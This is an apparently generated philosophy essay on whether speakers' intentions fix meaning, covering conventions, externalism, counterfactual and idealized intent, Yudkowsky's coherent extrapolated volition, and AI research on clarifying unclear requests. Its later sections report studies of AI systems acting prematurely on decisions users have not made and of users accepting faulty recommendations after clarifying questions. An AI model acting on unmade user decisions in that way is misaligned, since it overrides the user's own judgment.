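Recent conventionalists think language has many more rules than Griceans have noticed. Ernie Lepore and Matthew Stone argued in *Imagination and Convention* (2015) that much of what Griceans explain by guessing at intentions is part of the grammar. For example, English speakers may have a rule for making requests with "Can you pass the salt?" That would explain why "Can you please pass the salt?" sounds normal and "Are you able to please pass the salt?" sounds odd.

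Una Stojnić extends this approach to pronouns. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Most people take "she" to be Maya, but if Sita has poor eyesight and can see that far only with her red glasses on, it is easy to read "she" as Sita. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that only the speaker's intention can decide who "she" is. On Stojnić's account, it depends on how the sentences connect. "She" is Sita if the second sentence explains how Sita managed to see Maya, and Maya if it describes what Sita saw.

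This is an advance, because it shows that pronouns follow rules a speaker can't change at will. But something still has to determine which connection the speaker was making, and the obvious candidate is what she had in mind. Lepore and Stone largely accept this. They think a hearer's main task is to work out which grammatically allowed reading the speaker intended.

The speaker's intention has almost no effect on what some words refer to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Demonstratives and Indexicals* gives "I" and "today" as examples, in contrast to "this" and "that", which need a gesture or a special intention. If a man believes he is Charles de Gaulle and says "I am a general", he has made a claim about himself. If the manager writes "Delete them today" on a Wednesday that she believes is Thursday, her words mean that the files should be deleted on Wednesday.

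Devitt, in *Overlooking Conventions*, holds that conventions create linguistic meanings, and that the evidence for a convention is people regularly using an expression to convey a certain thing, not our intuitions. He applies this to Donnellan's example of "Smith's murderer" and concludes that using the phrase for a particular person one has in mind is an ordinary part of English. But he also thinks that by convention "that" refers to the thing the speaker has in mind, so knowing the convention is not enough to identify what the speaker referred to.

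His method does not settle what "old" means here. People regularly use the word for age and also for disuse, so the conventions allow either reading and give the assistant no reason to prefer one.

### Does meaning still need an intention?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that what a speaker's words mean depends partly on her intentions. Sounds and marks mean nothing by themselves, and people could have used any of them in endlessly many ways. Conventions narrow this down, but a speaker also has to connect her words to one set of conventions. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English and may be about the back of a car in British English, so its meaning depends on which English the speaker intends to use. They agree with Donnellan that intentions aren't enough. A speaker among Canadians in Toronto can't use the sentence to talk about a car if she has no reason to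 think they would understand. They also allow that the intentions can be implicit, since even children who don't know what a convention is can speak perfectly well.

They use this to argue that the output of language models, which they say lack the right intentions, is meaningless. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, reply to arguments of this kind that meaning is "a low bar". They say that people have communicative intentions, but that a person's words can mean something other than what she had in mind, and that a proper theory of human language applies to chatbots without changes. Legal theorists have a related dispute. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) reports that much legal philosophy treats a law as a message from an authority to citizens, and so considers intention necessary for creating law.

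Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument is convincing for "bat" and "boot". It would be very odd for Sita to say "A bat is stuck in the window" if she didn't know which kind it was. They extend the argument to "tall", claiming that it would be indeterminate what someone said with "Malik is quite tall" unless they intended to compare him with a group such as other five-year-olds. The argument goes too far if it implies that the remark is meaningless without such an intention. As MacFarlane observed, people often call children tall without having chosen a comparison group, and they still tell us something. Likewise, the manager could sensibly say "old" without choosing between its two standards.

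### Definite meanings and confused ideas

*Externalism* is the view that a person's surroundings and community help fix what her words and thoughts are about. Hilary Putnam argued for it in 1975 by imagining Twin Earth, which is just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry of water, a man called Oscar and his double on Twin Earth both say "water". The two are identical inside, apart from the water in their bodies. But Putnam held that Oscar is talking about H₂O and his double about XYZ, because those are the liquids they have dealt with.

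The speaker's community also helps determine what a word refers to. Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but when he said "elm" he was still talking about elms, because other people could tell the difference and he used the word as they did. He called this a division of linguistic labor.

Tyler Burge extended the argument from words to thoughts in 1979. He imagined a patient who has had arthritis for years and knows a good deal about it. The patient tells his doctor that the arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that this is impossible, because arthritis affects only the joints. The patient is surprised, but he gives up his belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

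Burge then imagines that the patient has the same internal history but lives in a community where people use "arthritis" for a wider range of complaints, including some in the thigh. There he would express a different belief, which might well be true. So what he believes depends partly on how other people use the word.

The real patient accepts the doctor's correction, which is good evidence that he meant arthritis. If he had his own private concept all along, one that applied to thighs, he should tell the doctor that he meant something else and was right. Burge recognizes that this has limits. If someone thinks "orangutan" is the word for a fruit drink and says he has orangutans for breakfast, we wouldn't say he believes that he has orangutans for breakfast.

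A speaker can therefore mean something definite while having a confused or incomplete idea of it, so a vague thought is not enough to show that the meaning is indeterminate. Schiffer's Tom couldn't distinguish one exact area of the park from another slightly larger one, but Oscar couldn't distinguish H₂O from XYZ either. The difference is that Oscar's surroundings contained only one of the two liquids, while nothing in the park marked off one area as "here".

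Even deferring to other people seems to require some intention. In an example that Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt from Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She knows nothing else about Peano, but when she repeats this to her teacher she says something false about him, because Gödel proved it. Kripke thought a name keeps its reference in this way only if the person who picks it up intends to use it for the same person as before. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and decide to give it to your pet aardvark, you aren't talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be very slight, perhaps no more than a general intention to belong to a linguistic community.

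Suppose the manager tells her assistant, "Keep the invoices", and she wrongly thinks that delivery notes are a kind of invoice. On Burge's view, the public meaning of "invoices" settles what she has asked him to keep, and an accountant could correct her about what invoices are. But she also wants the delivery notes, and if the assistant follows the public meaning exactly, he may delete them.

### Two ships called *Peerless*

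A public standard can fail to settle what was meant even when everyone involved has something definite in mind. In *Raffles v Wichelhaus*, an English case from 1864, Raffles agreed to sell 125 bales of cotton arriving from Bombay on a ship called the *Peerless*. Two ships of that name sailed from Bombay, one in October and one in December. The buyers said they meant the October ship. Raffles offered them cotton from the December ship, they refused it, and he sued.

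The court decided for the buyers but gave no reasons in the published report. Their lawyer had argued that there was no contract because the two sides never agreed on the same thing. Oliver Wendell Holmes, who later joined the U.S. Supreme Court, objected in 1881 that the law has nothing to do with the parties' private thoughts. In his view, the important point was that each side had *said* something different, because each had used a proper name for a different ship. But both sides used the same word in the same document, and it is hard to see what made Raffles's use of it refer to the December ship, apart from what he had in mind.

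Courts usually try to settle such disputes by asking how a reasonable person would understand the words. That didn't help here, because a reasonable person who knew about both ships couldn't have said which one the contract named. Modern American law adds that if only one side had reason to know that the other meant something different, the court adopts the other side's meaning. This is a sensible way to decide who should bear the cost of the mistake, but it assumes that at least one side meant something.

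So there was a fact about which ship Raffles and the buyers each meant, but none about which ship the contract referred to. The manager's case is different because no one had chosen a standard for "old" when she sent her message. The assistant also can't treat her whole request as void, as the court did with the contract, because she certainly asked him to delete some of those files.

### Who could correct the manager?

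Burge's patient deferred to his doctor, and the manager would probably defer to an accountant about invoices, but it is much less clear who could correct her about "old". Suppose she says that the proposal isn't old because someone opened it last week. A colleague might reply that it is four years old, but she could agree and still not count it as one of the old files. She hasn't misunderstood the word, and she wouldn't have misunderstood it if she had called the proposal old because of its age.

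Even if epistemicists are right that each standard for "old" has a hidden sharp boundary, the assistant would still need to know which standard to use.

Sometimes the community hasn't settled how a word applies. The philosopher Mark Wilson imagined an isolated people who see an airplane for the first time. They would call it a bird if they first saw it flying, but not if they first came across it on the ground. In either case they would think they were using the word as they always had. Before the airplane arrived, there was probably no fact about whether their word for "bird" covered it, and an elder who was asked would have had to decide whether it did.

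An organization can fill such a gap in advance. Suppose the manager's company has a records policy that defines an old file as one created more than seven years ago. If she was using "old" in the company's sense, she asked her assistant to leave the proposal alone, even if she had forgotten the seven-year cutoff. If she had never heard of the policy, he may still be wise to follow it, but he can't claim that she meant "old" in that sense.

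## Could we ask instead what the speaker would have wanted?

The assistant can use a records policy to decide what to do with the proposal, even if the policy doesn't reflect what the manager had in mind. He could also try to work out what she would have told him if the question had come up before she sent her message.

An example in *Philosophical Investigations* makes this approach look promising. Someone asks you to show the children a game, and you teach them to gamble with dice. "I didn't mean that sort of game," the person says. Wittgenstein asks whether the speaker must have thought of dice and excluded them when giving the order. Surely the speaker need not have, yet the complaint seems right. The manager had not thought about the proposal either, but if her assistant deletes it, she can't complain that he misunderstood her.

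*Counterfactual intent*, what the speaker would have intended had the question come up, seems to explain the difference. If you had asked the children's parent beforehand whether gambling would do, the parent would have immediately said no. But suppose the parent loves dice, would have said yes, and objects only because a grandmother has just walked in. Then the parent is lying when they say "I didn't mean that sort of game", so whether the complaint is fair seems to depend on what the parent would have said beforehand. Counterfactual intent is a disposition, like those Kripke's opponents used to explain what we mean by "plus", but it only has to cover cases that people actually meet.

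What someone would have wanted can't be the same as what they meant. If you order a coffee and would have said yes to a free slice of cake, you haven't ordered cake. Asking can also change the answer. Suppose a woman tells her husband to surprise her on her birthday. She would love a red scarf, but if he asks whether to get her one, she will say no because it would no longer be a surprise. The philosopher Robert Shope called this kind of problem the *conditional fallacy*. And some questions reveal nothing more about what the speaker meant. If you ask a man who says his broom is in the corner whether he meant the broomstick and the brush, he will probably say that he hadn't thought specially of either, and Wittgenstein thinks that is the right answer.

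### Gaps in contracts and laws

Lawyers have long filled gaps in laws and contracts by asking what the drafters would have wanted. Aristotle held that when a case arises that the maker of a general law did not foresee, a judge should decide it as the lawmaker would have done if present. The American judge Richard Posner recommended a similar approach to statutes. In English contract law, the best-known version comes from a 1939 case, *Shirlaw v Southern Foundries*. A court can treat an extra term as part of the contract if both sides would have testily answered "Oh, of course!" had an officious bystander suggested it during the negotiations.

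This test is demanding because the answer has to be so obvious that the question is annoying. A ban on gambling with the children would probably pass. Neither suggestion about the proposal would pass, because the manager wouldn't say "Oh, of course!" to either.

Frank Easterbrook, another American judge, objected in 1983 that judges can't reconstruct what a legislature would have done about a question it never reached, because the result could have depended on the order in which members voted on the alternatives. Individuals have a milder form of the same problem, and English courts have noticed it. In *Marks and Spencer v BNP Paribas* (2015), the UK Supreme Court warned that anyone using the bystander test must word the question with great care, and said that the answer that matters is the one reasonable people in the parties' position would give. That makes the test easier to apply, but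 it no longer tests what these particular parties would have wanted.

### When the nearest answers differ

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis gave the standard accounts of what makes a "would have" statement true. Both compare situations in which the "if" part holds by how closely they resemble the actual world. For Stalnaker (1968), "If A had happened, C would have happened" is true if C happens in the single closest situation in which A happens. Lewis (1973) did not assume that a single situation is closest. On his account, the statement is true if some situation in which A and C both happen is closer than any in which A happens and C doesn't.

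The two accounts differ when two possible situations are equally close to the actual one. Quine's example was the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian. If they had been compatriots, would Bizet have been Italian? They could both have been Italian or both French, and neither seems a smaller change.

Suppose the assistant had asked about the proposal on the day the manager wrote to him. He might have said, "There's a four-year-old draft in here that nobody finished. Can I delete it?" She hates clutter, so she would have told him to delete it. Or he might have said, "Your old colleague's proposal is still in here. Do you want to keep it?" That would have reminded her of someone she liked, and she would have told him to keep it. If he could just as easily have asked either question, she chooses to delete the proposal in some of the nearest situations and to keep it in others.

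| Statement | Stalnaker | Lewis |
|---|---|---|
| If he had asked about the proposal, she would have kept it | Neither true nor false | False |
| If he had asked about the proposal, she would have deleted it | Neither true nor false | False |
| At least one of the two statements above is true | True | False |

The entries for Stalnaker follow his later treatment of ties. He considers every way of breaking the tie and counts a statement as true only if it is true on all of them. Whichever way we break this tie, she would have kept the proposal or she would have deleted it, so the third statement is true even though neither of the first two is. The two philosophers disagree about the logic, but neither account makes either of the first two statements true.

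The assistant's habits of speech might break the tie, but then what she would have wanted depends on facts about him. If he always asks "Can I delete this?", the nearest situations in which he asks are ones in which he uses those words, and she would have told him to delete the proposal. If an assistant with different habits had received the same message, her counterfactual intent could have been different, though nothing about her had changed. That is hard to accept as an account of what she wanted.

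The dice case doesn't have this problem, because the parent would have said no however you put the question. Counterfactual intent works well when the answer stays the same despite changes in wording, timing and mood. Even then, it may not settle similar cases. The parent who rules out dice might hesitate over poker for matchsticks. Wittgenstein says that if someone else drew a sharp boundary around the word "game", he couldn't acknowledge it as the one he had always wanted to draw, because he hadn't wanted to draw one.

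### How much the question matters

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed in 1971 that people's answers can depend on how a researcher asks. They gave 173 people pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average, the two bets pay almost the same. Participants first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

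Someone who prefers the safer of two bets should ask at least as much for it as for the long shot. But 127 of the participants, or 73%, put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. If you wanted to give one of them the bet she wants, the bet you gave her would depend on whether you asked her to choose between the two or to price them.

This result, known as *preference reversal*, has held up well. Lichtenstein and Slovic found it again among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit it in 1979, but it persisted when they paid people according to their answers. However, Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu reported in 1990 that people largely stopped reversing their preferences after an experimenter traded with them and made money from their inconsistency. Other evidence of this kind has held up less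 well. When Drew Fudenberg and colleagues (2012) tried to repeat the finding that people's social security numbers affect what they will pay for ordinary goods, they found only very weak effects.

Slovic concluded that people often construct a preference when asked for one, instead of looking up one they already have. The betting experiments alone don't establish this. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman found in 1990 that most reversals happen because people set too high a price on the long shot, probably because they start from the large prize. So a participant may have wanted the safer bet all along and been bad at naming prices. Plott argued that people discover their preferences through practice, which would fit the finding that reversals fade. The experiments are strong evidence that a single answer can misrepresent what someone prefers, but weaker evidence that the person had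 no preference before being asked. Construction is more plausible for the manager, who has never faced a choice like this and has reasons on both sides.

### A better-informed manager

Each of the assistant's two questions mentioned only some of the facts. Perhaps he should imagine telling her everything relevant, giving her time to think, and then asking her. Her answer would express her *idealized intent*, which is what she would intend if she were better informed, more reflective or more consistent.

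Philosophers developed this idea mainly to explain what is good for a person, which differs from what she intends, but the difficulties carry over. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) lists Richard Brandt and Peter Railton among the many defenders of *full-information theories*. These philosophers start from the fact that satisfying someone's actual desires may do her no good. For example, a woman may long to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible.

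So the theories look to what she would want if she knew the facts. Shemmer (2011) explains in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* why this needs refining too. With full information, a laborer with little schooling would know advanced mathematics and might love proving theorems, but this hardly shows that he should spend his evenings on them now. Railton therefore proposed that a person's good is what his fully informed self would want his *actual* self to want.

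Critics have doubted that anyone should listen to this adviser. Norlin (1995), reviewing Connie Rosati's paper *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, sets out two of her objections. The first is that an adviser needs empathy to understand how it feels to have a friend who freely points out your faults, but a person who has no empathy may not care what an empathetic adviser wants for her. The second is that the adviser may be impossible. To appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness from the inside, it would have to change so completely between them that it had no personality of its own with which to prefer either.

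Sobel had argued the year before, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, that the approach is unworkable. If the adviser has to live each possible life to know what it is like, memories of the earlier lives will color the later ones. If it instead forgets each life before starting the next, its verdicts may conflict. Don Loeb objects, in a passage quoted in Fumagalli (2025), *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, that a fully informed counterpart would be so unlike the person that it is hard to see how his motivations "could be relevant to the subject's good".

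These are good objections to requiring *full* information. Norlin thinks Rosati doesn't prove her adviser impossible, and points out that she argues against an adviser who knows everything about the options, not one who knows as much as the person can know. In *Against utilitarianism*, the writer Gwern replies that Sobel's argument requires an adviser who never makes a mistake, which is more than we ask of any other method. Fumagalli defends a more modest standard, under which people need only accurate information and considered judgment, and how much information they need depends on the choice. The manager may only need to know what the proposal says, whether there is another copy, and why someone opened it last week, and she can learn all that without becoming a different person.

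### Why idealize at all?

David Enoch raised a problem that applies to modest idealization too. When you want to know the time, it makes sense to check that your watch has a good battery, because there is a correct time and a working watch is more likely to show it. But if the time simply *were* whatever your watch showed, any reading would be right, and you would have no such reason to check the battery. Enoch argued that people who think our idealized responses *make* things valuable face the same problem. They idealize our responses as if to make them more accurate, but on their view there is no independent value for those responses to track.

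The invoices are like the ordinary watch, because the manager has decided to keep them and better information about her helps her assistant find out what she decided. The proposal is like the strange watch. If she hasn't decided about it, an improved version of her has no decision to report, and we need some other reason to prefer the improved version's answer.

Sobel offers a reason for asking what a person would want if better informed. Someone who wants to know which ice cream you like best will have you clean your palate between flavors. This makes sure that you are responding to the ice cream and not to toothpaste, and it doesn't presuppose a correct favorite apart from your liking. Information similarly lets a person respond to what an option is really like. Enoch was not persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

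Sobel's reply seems right about facts. If the manager thinks the proposal is a page of rough notes and it is really forty pages of finished analysis, her answer isn't about the proposal. The reply is less helpful with other improvements, because it doesn't explain why her answer should count for more if she is calm or sympathetic, or has thought for a week, when she already knows what the file contains.

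### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) made idealized intent the goal of an imagined superintelligent AI. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, when it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's *decision* is for box A but his *volition* is for box B, since he would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was. A helper who hands over box A does what Fred asked but doesn't really help him.

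Yudkowsky wanted the AI to work out what all of humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to their own ideals, and had matured together for longer. The AI would act where people's extrapolated wishes agree. This is a far larger task than carrying out one user's instruction, though carrying out an instruction may lead to it.

Yudkowsky saw that extrapolation might not give a clear answer, and he named three ways it can go wrong:

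- *Spread*: the outcome is unpredictable, as when you have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- *Muddle*: the person contradicts herself, as when you would not want the banana if you got it but would complain if you didn't.
- *Distance*: the result is hard to explain to the present person. At a short distance Fred would readily agree, and at a long one he would find his own volition incomprehensible.

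He proposed different rules depending on how serious the trouble was. A person helping a friend should not go beyond what the friend would readily accept if told, because people are too quick to interfere with others for their own good. The AI should need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. For example, if our distant future selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that would be a good reason for the AI to stop anyone from destroying all of it, but a poor reason to fill our lives with it. Where humanity's course depends on decisions it has not yet made, the AI should leave the options open. If the whole system becomes too chaotic, the AI should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down safely rather than guess.

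So the original proposal assumes that there is a suitable way to extrapolate people's wishes, but not that everyone has a complete set of hidden ones. Yudkowsky says a suitable extrapolation is one that proceeds as we would wish it to, and he left the method to later work.

### Which idealization?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2021 that there may be no single right method for working out what a person would want if she were smarter and better informed. People's desires, habits and principles are tangled together and often conflict, and the method is supposed to turn them into a coherent set of values. So we can't choose a method by checking that it preserves those values, as we could if a person had a fixed goal stored in her mind.

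Suppose a novel contains no false claims and turns nearly every reader into an egoist. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. Her idealized self is selfish if her idealization includes reading the book, but may remain generous if it doesn't. Before reading it, she would call the change brainwashing, and afterward she would say the book had opened her eyes. More information doesn't settle which description is correct, because she already knows exactly what the book would do.

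Carlsmith considers three ways to choose a procedure. We could give the person all the facts, but the order in which she learns them might affect what she ends up valuing, and she can't settle a conflict between two things she wants for their own sake with facts alone. We could use the procedure she now prefers, but she may be torn or mistaken about that too. Or we could use the one she would prefer once idealized. That is circular, and far too many procedures would pass, since people who have been through a process of persuasion often approve of it. He concludes that at some point a person has to choose what to value, and that no hypothetical self can do this for her.

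Shemmer reaches a related result from a smaller case. One fully informed version of you has undergone a religious conversion that the evidence permits but doesn't require, and wants you to convert too. Another version, with the same information, did not convert and wants you to stay as you are. Shemmer argues that on some readings of Railton's theory, your good is then indeterminate.

A defender can accept all this and still point out that a person's idealized selves would agree about a lot. Carlsmith allows that few of anyone's plausible idealized selves would devote their lives to eating bricks. Similarly, some people are clearly bald, although nobody can say exactly how many hairs it takes not to be. One reader of Gwern's essay suggested that if some well-informed versions of you recommend one life and some another, the two lives are incomparable, but the comparisons on which all the versions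 agree still hold.

This reply is strong for everyday instructions, because most need very little idealization. Any sensible procedure will tell Fred that the diamond is in box B. If the manager asks her assistant to delete the only copy of a budget because she thinks it is a duplicate, nearly every way of informing her will lead her to withdraw the request. The reply is much weaker for Yudkowsky's larger project. Nobody has run any of these procedures, so we can only hope that they would mostly agree about humanity's future.

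There may or may not be a definite answer for the proposal. Perhaps someone opened it last week because a client wants it, and the manager would say "Keep it" as soon as she heard, whichever question her assistant asked. Then he can keep it with a clear conscience, even though she never meant him to. But if the only considerations are her dislike of clutter and her fondness for the colleague who wrote it, she might choose either way even if she knew everything about the file. She would delete it if she had just spent a weekend clearing out her attic, and keep it if she had just had lunch with the colleague. Yudkowsky's advice to leave options open favors keeping it for now, since she can delete it later. That is a good reason to wait for her decision, and it is equally good if she would decide to delete the file.

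## What goes wrong when an AI system treats an unformed intention as a hidden one?

An assistant who waits for the manager to decide about the proposal accepts that the manager hasn't decided yet. Researchers who train AI systems to handle unclear requests mostly assume instead that the user has a complete goal in mind and has left part of it out, so they conclude that the system should ask for the missing part.

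The assumption is easy to see in the instructions researchers write for their systems. Many train and test with simulated users, which are language models playing a person. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), the instructions tell a simulated user that has asked an ambiguous question, "You know exactly what you meant." The instructions in *IntentRL* (2026) tell a research assistant to find the "single most critical" piece of missing information and ask about it. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) measures how much "omitted intent" a system can recover.

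This works well for the invoices, which the manager has decided to keep. It may even work for the proposal, because she will probably form a preference on the spot if the assistant shows her the file and asks whether to keep it. But an open question, such as what she wants done with unfinished work in general, may get no useful answer.

*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) gives the hypothetical example of someone who asks an AI system for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The first draft feels wrong, but she can't say why, so she asks for a "unique tone". The system asks what kind, and she doesn't know. The next draft is too emotional and the one after that is too distant. These unsatisfactory drafts help her more than the question did, but it takes several more turns for her to realize that she wants the narrator to be restrained while still revealing something personal.

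### Training a system to help people discover what they want

Kim and colleagues built a training method, also called DiscoverLLM, for cases like this. Their simulated user starts with a few vague requirements and gains more specific ones when the system brings them up. Let *Iₜ* be the set of requirements she has at turn *t*, and *R(Iₜ)* the refinements she could adopt next. If the system's reply *rₜ* asks directly about a refinement *I′*, or includes it in a draft, then φ(*rₜ*, *I′*) = 1. Otherwise it is 0. After each reply, her requirements become:

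*Iₜ₊₁* = *Iₜ* ∪ {*I′* ∈ *R(Iₜ)* : φ(*rₜ*, *I′*) = 1}

Suppose a user wants a poem with an animal in it, and "a pet" is one way she could narrow that request. If the system writes about a dog, she adds "a pet" to her requirements, and "a cat" becomes a possible next refinement. She can't ask for a cat until the system mentions one, so she can answer "Would you like a cat?" but not "What type of pet?"

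The requirements form trees, with general ones at the top and specific ones below. Each related alternative the system offers adds 0.25 to the score of the requirement it nearly matches, and the requirement also moves up a stage when this score passes a random threshold between 0 and 1. If the threshold for "a cat" is 0.6, a dog and a rabbit bring the score only to 0.5, but a hamster in the next reply brings it to 0.75. "A cat" is then *emerging*, which means the simulated user can hint at a smaller animal but can't yet name it.

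The system earns a reward for each reply:

Reward = |*Iₜ₊₁*| − |*Iₜ*| − min(λ · max(0, length − τ), 1)

A reply gets one point for every requirement the user discovers and loses up to one point for length. Kim and colleagues usually deducted 0.001 points for each token (a word or part of a word) beyond 250, so a reply of 750 tokens lost half a point. They used these rewards to pick the better of two replies at each turn, then trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, on the results.

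The most informative comparison is with CollabLLM, a version of the same Llama model that other researchers had trained to work with users through follow-ups and clarifying questions. The table gives the share of requirements that simulated users discovered in five turns, excluding those that all models or no models uncovered.

| Model | Creative writing | Technical writing | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
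| Plain Llama | 38.2% | 49.1% | 45.6% |
| Llama with instructions to help users discover what they want | 37.7% | 43.6% | 40.0% |
| CollabLLM | 37.3% | 45.8% | 43.0% |
| DiscoverLLM | 42.4% | 49.0% | 51.6% |

CollabLLM did worse than plain Llama on all three tasks. Kim and colleagues attribute this to its asking questions that the simulated users couldn't answer. But the rules of their simulation prevent users from answering open questions about anything they haven't discovered, so these results can't show how often real people are unable to answer such questions.

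A fairer test uses CollabLLM's own simulated user, who has a finished article in mind from the start. DiscoverLLM's documents still came closer to that article, scoring 0.274 on a standard measure of similarity, compared with 0.214 for CollabLLM and 0.239 for plain Llama. So showing people options may help even when they have a hidden goal.

Kim and colleagues also recruited 75 people online to write a story, poem or personal essay with one of three systems: plain Qwen, Qwen instructed to help users discover what they want, or DiscoverLLM. Among plain Qwen users, 80% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 72% for Qwen with instructions and 84% for DiscoverLLM. If each group had 25 people, as these percentages suggest, one more person gave DiscoverLLM that rating than gave it to plain Qwen. DiscoverLLM users also spent less time on the task and were satisfied earlier. One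 wrote that it "anticipated what I was thinking", while another complained that it had removed an idea when asked to adjust it. Nobody in the study used CollabLLM, so the study doesn't show whether real people do better with options than with clarifying questions.

### Where the simulated user's wishes come from

To build the trees, Kim and colleagues started from finished stories, news articles and drawings. They had a language model list the specific requirements each one met, make the list vaguer in several steps, and arrange the results from general to specific. The simulated user starts near the general end and works back toward the original.

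The method's main limit is that the simulated user can only discover an intention that was fixed in advance. If the original poem was about a cat, she can come to want a cat but never a parrot. If the system writes a wonderful poem about a parrot, the program counts it as a near miss and moves her closer to wanting a cat, whereas a real person might decide on the parrot. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they model "discovery rather than construction", and that a system has more influence over people who construct their intentions during the conversation.

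So DiscoverLLM still assumes a hidden goal, though one hidden even from the user. That fits the holidaymaker who learns what she likes from a bad cruise. It doesn't fit the proposal if the manager's answer would depend on how the question was worded, because the simulated user's final requirements are the same however the system asks.

The method also assumes that people never reverse a requirement. To check this, Kim and colleagues had a language model flag possible reversals in the 75 conversations, then reviewed the flagged ones themselves. Only four (5.3%) contained a genuine reversal, such as asking for free verse and later for rhyme. This is decent evidence that people seldom contradict themselves openly in a writing task of about 15 minutes. The true figure could be higher, since they didn't review the conversations the model hadn't flagged.

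The check can't show that people were discovering intentions they already had. If someone has no setting in mind for her story, accepts the first one the system suggests, and builds on it, she won't reverse herself either. A better test would give different sets of options to people who make the same request. If they ended up wanting much the same thing, they were probably discovering what they already wanted.

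### The Fantasia problem

In Disney's *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to do his chores and falls asleep, and the broom keeps fetching water until the room floods. In *Position: Alignment has a Fantasia Problem*, Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) call it a *Fantasia interaction* when an AI system treats a request as complete and acts on decisions the user hasn't made yet. They blame this partly on training methods designed as if users knew exactly what they wanted. They describe three overlapping failures and propose a way to measure each.

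| Failure | What happens | Proposed measure |
|---|---|---|
| Premature execution | The system writes the whole essay when the user has only a topic | How far the system committed itself, times how unclear the user was, times how much revision followed |
| False satisfaction | A student is pleased to get a worked solution but doesn't learn the method | How far the user's satisfaction falls some time after the conversation |
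| Anchoring | The first draft limits what the user considers afterward | How closely the final version resembles the system's early suggestions |

Nobody has yet used these measures in a study. An obvious weakness of the anchoring measure is that it would also count a user who kept an early suggestion because it was good.

The paper is mostly argument. Its evidence is other people's research, on topics such as vague prompts and models that agree too readily with users, and the researchers' own reading of some sample exchanges. They wrote requests for help with writing, studying and math, and gave them to CollabLLM and Star-Gate, two systems trained to ask questions. CollabLLM often gave a full answer too soon. Star-Gate often asked needless questions, such as one about the user's "social life" when the request was to improve a paragraph. No real users took part, and the researchers themselves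 decided what the ideal reply would have been.

Many of the sample cases also depend on things the user knows but hasn't said. In one, the user is a French children's author with limited English whose publisher wants a book proposal in English. A sensible question would have revealed this. The cases are good evidence that these two systems ask poor questions, but weaker evidence that users' goals are unformed.

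An experiment on clarifying questions comes closer to testing false satisfaction. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people make everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, with an AI assistant. Half answered two questions about their preferences before each recommendation. Everyone received one sound recommendation and two that broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing a two-week wait for a lock that had to be installed within a week.

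People who answered questions felt better understood and more satisfied, but they spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They also accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39%. They were more likely to accept a faulty recommendation when the fault was in a part the assistant had asked about (60%) than when it was elsewhere (43%).

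The recommendations also fitted these people's stated preferences better, so the effect may not come from the questions alone. Zheng and colleagues didn't ask whether anyone was less satisfied later, which is what Jo and colleagues mean by false satisfaction. Still, the results are a warning for systems that ask about unformed details. A user who picks an answer only because the system asked may then check the result less carefully, and so might not notice that she doesn't want it.

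Users may also accept an answer that doesn't satisfy them. Amin, Adatepe and colleagues (2026), in *Conversations in Space*, talked to eight expert users, one of whom was scared to ask for changes to an answer that was "90% right" in case the system ruined it. A record of the conversation might wrongly suggest that this user was satisfied.

Jo and colleagues recommend that a system work out what stage the user has reached, offer questions and ideas early on, and carry out the task once the user knows what they want. This could be tiresome for people who don't care about a detail. The manager, for example, would not want help working out how she feels about the order of deletion. Jo and colleagues accept that there is a tension between ease of use and paternalism.

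### Tests in which users change their minds

Researchers have begun to test AI systems with users whose goals change. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, turned problems with known answers into conversations of up to seven turns. The user twice adds a detail, twice changes one, and twice switches to a related task. Someone might ask for a restaurant in New York, change that to Brooklyn, and then ask to book a table. The last turn always arrives at the original problem, so the known answer can still be used to grade the system.

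The table shows the percentage of problems that three of the nine models solved, first with the whole problem in one message and then with the changing request.

| Model | Math | Database queries | Web search | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 → 82 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |

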